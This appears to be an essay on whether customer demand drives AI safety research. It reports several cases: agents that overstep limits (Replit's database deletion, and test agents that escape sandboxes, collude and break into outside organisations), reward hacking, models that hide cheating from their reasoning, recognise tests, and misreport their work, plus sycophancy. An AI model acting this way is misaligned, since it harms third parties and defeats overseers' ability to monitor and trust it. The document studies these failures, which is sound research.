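When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a company that sells more capable models will improve its score without doing any accident research. It can also present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater ability does not solve.

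Checking whether safety benchmark scores correlate with model capability is a useful test, but correlation doesn't show what causes an improvement. The companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training, which may explain some of the correlation. A weak correlation also doesn't mean there is no demand for solving a problem, since businesses will pay for a model that resists planted instructions or expresses uncertainty accurately. The relationship could also change, since a future model might answer every question in the ETHICS benchmark correctly and still behave badly.

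Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to predict which research industry would pay for. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), he gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent human extinction, how neglected they were, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030.

| Area | Helps prevent extinction | Neglected in 2015 | Neglected in 2020 | Neglected in 2030 (forecast) |
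|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch argued that a company cannot sell AI that ignores its user's wishes or breaks on unfamiliar inputs, so companies would pay for research on both problems. Extra work on them by people worried about extinction would mostly help companies release products sooner. He expected companies to do less about harms involving many people and many AI systems, because no single customer needs those solved.

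These scores are Critch's own judgment, and few people would agree with all of them. Someone who thinks extinction would most likely come from one AI system misunderstanding its instructions would rate preference learning much higher. But Critch was right that companies would invest heavily in preference learning, and agent foundations has become even more neglected than he forecast. Interpretability is an encouraging case for the market argument, because he thought it both valuable and likely to attract industry funding.

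### How a safety method became a product

Training on human feedback is the best example of accident research that customers now pay for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. If an engineer specifies a goal slightly wrong, the system may meet the specification without doing what the engineer intended. The researchers instead asked people to compare two short clips of a system's behaviour and say which was better.

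A second model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips score a and b, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. The system then trained to get higher scores. It learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

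OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Training on human feedback teaches it to answer instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way, in late 2022.

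Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique that customer demand spread through the AI industry, probably faster than a regulator could have. But customers did not fund the original research. When OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations, Google was covering DeepMind's losses, and neither lab sold a chatbot. Customers started paying about five years later, once the method made products better.

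The method also came to serve customers' wants better than it addressed its inventors' worries. It trains a model to produce whatever people rate highly, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this can include flattery. It works less well when people can't judge an answer, such as a long program or an argument they can't follow. Delaney and colleagues describe work on this problem, known as scalable oversight, as more speculative and less attractive to companies. This work matters most for AI that is more capable than the people checking it.

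Some safety researchers think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm overall, because it made chatbots profitable and so sped up the AI race. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on the method, has replied that others would soon have found something similar, though neither side can show what would have happened without it. He has also argued that trying the simplest method first was a necessary step towards better ones.

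### Interpretability on a shorter deadline

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely how a neural network works by breaking it into understandable parts, but this proved difficult. On December 3, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One newer tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates a model's internal activity into readable text.

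Lindsey's reasons for an 18-month limit have little to do with sales. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they do write reveals less. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI found something similar with GPT-6 Astra.

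Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Two competing companies reached the same decision, and both said they did so to make advanced AI safer.

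Companies also have a commercial reason to fund interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that businesses avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work partly because nobody can set firm limits on what it will do. Some decisions, such as whether to grant a mortgage, also legally require an explanation. These incentives were apparently not enough to keep the original programme as the team's main focus.

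Universities could continue the longer-term work. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research doesn't require the largest models and suits academics, who need to publish papers. But universities can't easily study a company's unreleased models, so research that depends on the newest models will happen only if the companies do it.

### What companies spend and what safety is worth

Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in the week of July 13–20. This is close to the 5% that Gan's model assumes.

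The share of computing power probably understates Anthropic's effort. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. Salaries may be the larger cost. But the report also says that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checking, and only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

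AI companies do not always give safety research the resources they promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what society should be willing to pay. He starts with the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

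Jones then uses the value that economists put on small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies typically use about $10 million per life saved, which implies that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year's output per person. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, it would be worth spending around 5% of output each year to remove it. Jones also models the case in which spending removes only part of the risk, and concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if future generations are given no weight.

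One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, or roughly $900 per person. At $10 million per life, a year of that spending pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by about 1 in 11,000.

Companies spend far less than this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If it spent all of that on computing power for research, 6% would be $4 billion, and five such companies would spend a total of $20 billion, a fifteenth of Jones's minimum. Investors' money could raise the total, but Anthropic also has to pay for the computers that serve its customers, so $4 billion is probably too high.

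Jones's figure depends heavily on how well money reduces the risk. If researchers have run out of promising ideas, even a large danger doesn't justify spending much more on research. Jones estimates what society as a whole should pay, and companies would not be expected to cover all of it. In Tsoy's model, a provider spends too little even on the reliability that its own customers want. Most of what the United States gave up in the pandemic was lost production, so the cost of developing AI more slowly would count towards Jones's total in the same way as a grant to a laboratory.

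## AI incidents sorted by who was harmed

A company's response to an accident can show more about what makes it act than its budget or list of papers, because it has to decide, often in public, what to fix and how quickly. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 harmed different parties: a paying customer, users who often enjoyed the fault, strangers whose photographs users altered, and organisations that AI agents broke into during tests of models that were not yet on sale.

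### Replit's agent deletes a customer's database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs programs from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing it in what NDTV described as a 12-day coding experiment. He told the agent not to change the code. It then deleted the live database, which held real records, and made up data. When he asked about restoring the database, the agent told him it was impossible.

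Lemkin lost less than he had feared. He wrote on July 18, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the agent had been wrong and that restoring the database had worked after all.

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because the database was his, and his complaint reached Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. On July 20 Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit had started separating live databases from the ones its agent experiments on over the weekend. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also improving its system for undoing changes and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

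Replit responded quickly to customer pressure, and within two days of Lemkin's complaint it was making its product safer for everyone. But nobody learned much about AI accidents, because none of the changes depended on knowing why the agent had ignored a plain instruction or given a false answer about the backup. Software teams have kept live and test databases apart for decades, and Lemkin wrote that he had learned years earlier never to touch the live one. Replit builds its agent largely on other companies' models, so limiting what the agent could reach was much easier than changing how it behaved. It was also a sensible choice, since a barrier works whatever caused the mistake.

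### OpenAI withdraws a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Users' ratings were part of the cause. The update added another training score, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments would suggest.

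Users also helped the update pass its final checks. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Its researchers had already been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its pre-release checks, so the research did not prevent the accident.

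The people harmed most were probably those who acted on bad advice, and nobody knows how many did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a small fraction would be a lot of people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the case concerns months of conversations, not only the April update.

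Users posted examples of the flattery online almost at once. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it acted without an order from any regulator. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and to test every new model for sycophancy.

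Some accident research followed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of flattering answers on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

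OpenAI restored the version that had preceded the April update, and many users liked its warmth or had grown used to it, so the protest does not prove that people wanted flattery. Users' ratings had made the model more flattering, and their complaints got that version withdrawn. Another group, including paying customers, then got back a model that flattered more than its replacement. A developer that follows demand in this market has to decide which users to listen to, and OpenAI concluded in May that it could not leave that decision to the ratings.

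### Grok alters photographs of strangers

Starting in late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. According to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users*, the images included women and children in minimal clothing, often without their consent.

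Users deliberately asked Grok for pornographic images of real people, so the harm was mostly misuse and not an accident. But xAI's rules already banned such images, so Grok also failed to refuse requests that broke them. The users got the images they wanted, and the people harmed were those in the photographs, who may never have used Grok.

Researchers and victims could see the problem because much of it happened in public posts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that researchers found Grok was making thousands of such images an hour. On January 9, about two weeks after the images began to spread, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone.

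Victims and lawmakers called limiting the feature to paying subscribers insulting and ineffective. X argued that payment makes it easier to identify people who abuse the feature, which is probably true, and the limit must have reduced the number of images. But it also made the feature a benefit of subscribing, and the victims could not cancel in protest because they were not subscribers.

Governments applied most of the pressure that followed. Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that the limit on free users did not satisfy European authorities. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and later in January it opened a formal investigation.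 Creatives Unite's *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* reports that X then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the tools altogether in places where they are illegal. The protection from that last measure therefore depends on where the user is.

X announced blocks but no research into why Grok had complied. It may not have needed any, because other developers already knew how to make an image tool refuse most such requests. Those refusals are still imperfect. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people can misuse image generators from Google and OpenAI in the same way. It also reports that the Commission can fine X up to 6% of its yearly revenue. A fine of that size would give xAI a reason to care about harm to people who will never be its customers.

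### AI agents break out of tests

Before OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they test how well it can carry out cyberattacks to learn which safeguards it needs. These tests are supposed to run on computers that the model cannot leave. In 2026, agents at both companies reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained some private data. They also took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was reward hacking, with the agents looking for a way to cheat on test questions they could not answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 questions, and those 198 made up 93% of the questions the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately,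 but they had found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. Some of them refused to take part.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, so any customer pressure would have come from people who had lost nothing.

Staff at OpenAI missed several chances to notice sooner what the agents were doing. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the security team blocked some of the routes they had used, but the team's leaders did not realise that agents were cooperating. The tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and two days later the company told the public that its agents were responsible.

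Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents on July 23, after reading OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

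The fault appeared in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, because Claude could attack real systems only when someone had left the internet connected by mistake, which was rare. When Anthropic later recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A low accident rate can therefore hide a high rate of bad behaviour under conditions that seldom arise. The simulation may exaggerate the rate of bad behaviour, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that nothing around them was real.

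### What the two companies changed

The simplest fix was to seal the test computers properly, much as Replit separated its databases. Both companies did that and then went much further. OpenAI paused a type of training for the models it was preparing to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

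Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pauses in cyberattack tests, a pause of several weeks in its riskier training, and a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. To study the cause, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks with flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Models that Anthropic had trained normally did not behave as badly.

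Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. It would have kept this explanation if it had only reconnected the barriers, but closer study led it to conclude that Claude had ignored strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers changed the record of what Mythos 5 had seen to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

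Customers had some interest in this work, even though none of them had lost anything. An agent that cheats on a test question may also cheat when a programmer asks it to fix a bug, for example by writing code that passes the check without solving the problem. Anthropic had found this behavior in Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. In April 2026, months before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. The same research can therefore improve a coding product and make a break-in less likely. This is among the best evidence for the last and most doubtful part of the market argument, that work on customers' problems also prevents serious accidents.

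Market demand has a limited effect, however, because customers had for more than a year wanted agents that do not cheat, and the break-ins happened anyway. OpenAI had also protected its customers much better than it protected outsiders. The agents in its test ran without the instructions, filters and monitoring that accompany its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in those tests. It says the improved system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards partly to measure what the models could do without them, which is a reasonable aim, but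 the resulting harm fell on Hugging Face.

### Who put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation of the breach at his company (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A public interest law group, not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

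Anthropic looked for incidents because a competitor had published its own failure. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, observed that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic might answer that it looked within two days of having a reason to do so. Both points are fair, and they suggest that publicity about one company's accidents can do more to improve safety at another company than either company's customers do.

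Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must identify and limit the dangers those models create. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and first used it that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss models that escape control.

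By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. If these lawyers are right, neither the main European law on AI safety nor customer demand protects outsiders from a model that its developer has not yet put on the market.

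### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bore the loss | First change aimed at the fault | Main outside pressure | Research into the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer | 2 days after he complained | The customer's public posts | None announced |
| GPT-4o | Users and people close to them | 3 days after the release began | Users' public complaints | Some, on flattery |
| Grok | People in the photographs | About 2 weeks after the images spread | Governments | None announced |
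| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face and others | About 8 weeks after staff saw early signs | None before OpenAI acted | Extensive |
| Anthropic's agents | Outside organisations | About 6 months after the earliest incident | OpenAI's announcement | Extensive |

Companies responded fastest when the complaints came from customers, which fits the theory of third-party harm. But speed also depends on how visible a fault is. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, while the break-ins left traces in records that hardly anyone read.

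GPT-4o and Grok make a better comparison, because millions of people could see both faults and each company could have switched the feature off within a day or so. OpenAI withdrew its update less than a week after releasing it. xAI took about two weeks to restrict its feature and at first kept it available to paying users. The difference is consistent with companies caring more about users than about strangers, but it may just reflect different attitudes to safety, and many Grok users wanted the images.

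The research column shows the opposite pattern. Replit, whose customer had a real grievance, announced no research, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers had lost nothing, did the most. One reason is that Replit had an easy remedy that dealt with the whole problem, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic expect later models to find ways around any barrier. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and its own network had also been compromised, so not all the harm fell on outsiders. Both companies also sell agents to businesses, which are unlikely to buy one that might attack a stranger's computers, so concern for future sales may have played some part. The companies' accounts are mainly about losing control of more capable models, and outsiders have no good way to separate these motives.

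### What incident reports leave out

These four cases are all public scandals, and anyone can find a striking case to support almost any view of AI companies. When market pressure leads a company to fix a fault, the public rarely hears about it. Suppose that a developer's customers run into 1,000 faults in a year, and the developer quietly fixes 980 of them. Journalists hear about some of the other 20, so the company looks careless with its customers even though it fixed 98% of the faults. The public record also leaves out failures that nobody notices. Without Anthropic's search, two of the organisations that its models entered might still not know it had happened.

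Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the Hugging Face break-in when it published its technical report. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research conducted a separate investigation of how OpenAI's models behaved and published their own report the same day, which makes the account of the models' behaviour more trustworthy. Replit and xAI offered no comparable outside report.

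The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports, gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Many recent entries concern faked videos and scams, whose victims had bought nothing from the AI's developer. These entries suggest that a lot of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, but the database probably exaggerates their share, because most of these entries describe misuse and newspapers are more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a company's wrong invoices. The database also keeps no systematic record of how fast companies responded or whether they studied the cause, so it can't show whether companies respond faster when customers are hurt.

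Automatic databases can also contain wrong or outdated information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about incidents. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists Lemkin's data loss as permanent, although he got the data back. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to badly configured test computers, an explanation Anthropic first gave and has since revised. A researcher who counted causes from entries like this would conclude that the models themselves had little to do with the break-ins.

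Developers can search for incidents more thoroughly than the people who run these databases, because developers hold the records. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic chose which records to include, and one of its own models did most of the reading. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to the records and to its employees, initially for eight weeks.

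## Failures that customers cannot see

Customers can complain only about faults they notice. The market argument depends on the assumption that research prompted by these complaints will also prevent faults nobody has noticed, such as those that appear only after release or in more capable models. Today's customers have little reason to pay for research into a future model's faults, so protection against those faults would have to be a by-product of fixing present ones. Models that cheat on programming tasks are the best example of how fixing a present fault could have this effect.

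### A complaint that led to research

Programmers check code with tests, and AI developers reward a model in training when its code passes them. The model may then learn to write code that returns only the answers needed to pass the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, often did this, and customers complained. One programmer reported that Anthropic's coding agent kept writing a function that worked only for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, because that was enough to pass the tests.

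Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 three months later. In their system card, a report on how the models did in testing, Anthropic put the average fall in this kind of cheating at 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. It used three sets of tasks:

- Solvable problems. Staff chose hard problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to cheat and checked that each had an honest solution. They counted cheating with automated monitors that read the model's work, and also with hidden tests, which catch code written only to pass the visible ones.
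- Impossible tasks. These looked like ordinary customer requests but contained a secret flaw, such as a faulty test, so a model could succeed only by cheating. Some of the requests told the model not to cheat and to report any problem.
- Tasks from two of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models.

| How often the model cheated | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
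| Solvable problems, by the monitors' count | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Solvable problems, by the hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

A plain average of these six rates gives a fall of 69% for Sonnet 4 but only 61% for Opus 4. Anthropic corrected one of the Opus 4 figures in September 2025, and the 67% figure was probably calculated before that.

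One impossible task was to write a program that computes integrals and passes four tests, one of which had a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct code, then added lines that returned the expected answer for every test, and listed these special cases among the program's features. When told not to do this, it still added a special case for the faulty test. Without that instruction, Opus 4 also cheated, though it pointed out that the test looked wrong. With the instruction, it added no special cases and explained which test was faulty.

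Besides blocking the behaviour customers had complained about, Anthropic did work within months that is accident research by any reasonable definition. It improved its monitoring during training, taught human reviewers to recognise cheating, closed loopholes in training tasks, and rewrote instructions that did not match the behaviour being rewarded. It also ran the tests throughout training to catch problems early.

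The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic chose the solvable problems because the older model had cheated on them, so almost any other model would have looked better. The monitors also recorded a much larger drop in cheating on those problems (80% for Opus 4 and 91% for Sonnet 4) than the hidden tests did (43% and 48%). Monitors are best at finding the kinds of cheating their designers have already seen, while hidden tests can also catch unfamiliar kinds but flag some honest mistakes.

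The fault did not go away. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when told not to, according to a summary of its system card in *Reward Hacking*. Those rates were lower than any earlier Claude model's. Instructions had less effect on some other models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, includes results for a model that cheated in 80% of runs, and still in 80% when the request added "Please do not cheat." It cheated in 95% of runs when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

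### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat on code also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, though nobody had trained it to do these things.

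Three countermeasures helped:

- Preventing the cheating itself.
- Giving the model more varied safety training. Training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.
- Telling the model during training that taking the shortcut was acceptable in that setting. It went on cheating, but the cheating no longer spread to other behaviour.

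The researchers' explanation for the last result is that a model that cheats normally learns both the trick and that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. If the instructions permit the trick, using it doesn't break a rule.

If cheating and dangerous behaviour share a cause, programmers who complain about fake solutions are helping to protect people who have never used the product. But two of the countermeasures fit the market argument badly. Permitting the shortcut removes the dangerous behaviour but not the cheating that customers complain about, so no customer would notice the benefit. Conversation-based training left dangerous behaviour in place, but someone who only chatted with the model would have seen nothing wrong with it.

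The researchers supplied the cheating methods, picked the vulnerable tasks and never released the model, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. Later work has had similar results. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks produced a model that attacked other systems. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

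Comparing models already on sale is a weak way to tell whether fixing one fault would fix others. *Why do models task game* studies models that cheat on long programming jobs, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, and reports signs that the same models are overconfident elsewhere, for example when someone asks about software that does not exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain this, but so could the developers' priorities, since a company that works hard on one fault probably works hard on others. If priorities are the explanation, the correlation only reflects how careful each company is, and fixing the cheating would not fix the other faults.

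### A penalty that hid the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report:

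| Change over the course of training | |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the written reasoning | −61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves | +26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the signs of cheating in the solutions are proportional to the number of cheats, there were about 126 cheats at the end of training for every 100 early on. The number that the reasoning left out would have risen from about 11 to 46.

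Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had stopped the model from mentioning it. The accident happened in a small run that was not part of any model Google sells, and one accident is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. But OpenAI researchers had found the same pattern in a deliberate experiment in 2025. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

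Customer pressure could lead a developer to deliberately remove evidence of its model's failures. Suppose a developer shows customers its model's reasoning, and they complain when they see it considering whether to fake a result. The easiest response is to train the model not to write such things. The complaints would stop, but the developer would lose one of its best ways of detecting the cheating. Customers can't reward a developer for refusing to do this unless they know about it.

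### Models that recognise tests

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cyberattack exercises with clear rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Some models looked up solutions online, and some attacked systems outside the exercise. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal all of the cheating.

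The institute cautioned that none of this implies a human-like intention to deceive. It also thought that how much a model cheats depends largely on how its developer trained it, not only on how capable it is. This is encouraging because it means developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

Cheating can also make it harder to tell how capable a model is, which developers need to know when they choose safeguards. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or far more than 16, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

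Tests are most misleading when a model behaves better because it recognises them. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests. By February 2026 this had become more common across the industry, and Bengio and colleagues warned that it could lead developers to miss dangerous capabilities before release. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

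In November 2026, a researcher who writes as peralice found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, made little difference. It cheated in 57% of runs when not told and 53% when told.

A possible innocent explanation is that mentioning a test of behaviour reminds the model that behaviour matters, much as an instruction not to cheat did for Claude 4. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Another of peralice's findings is harder to explain innocently. Fable 5.2 seldom cheated in most of the tasks, but when the grading software flagged cheating, the model's account of its work was so plausible that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. The model had described its solutions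 as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

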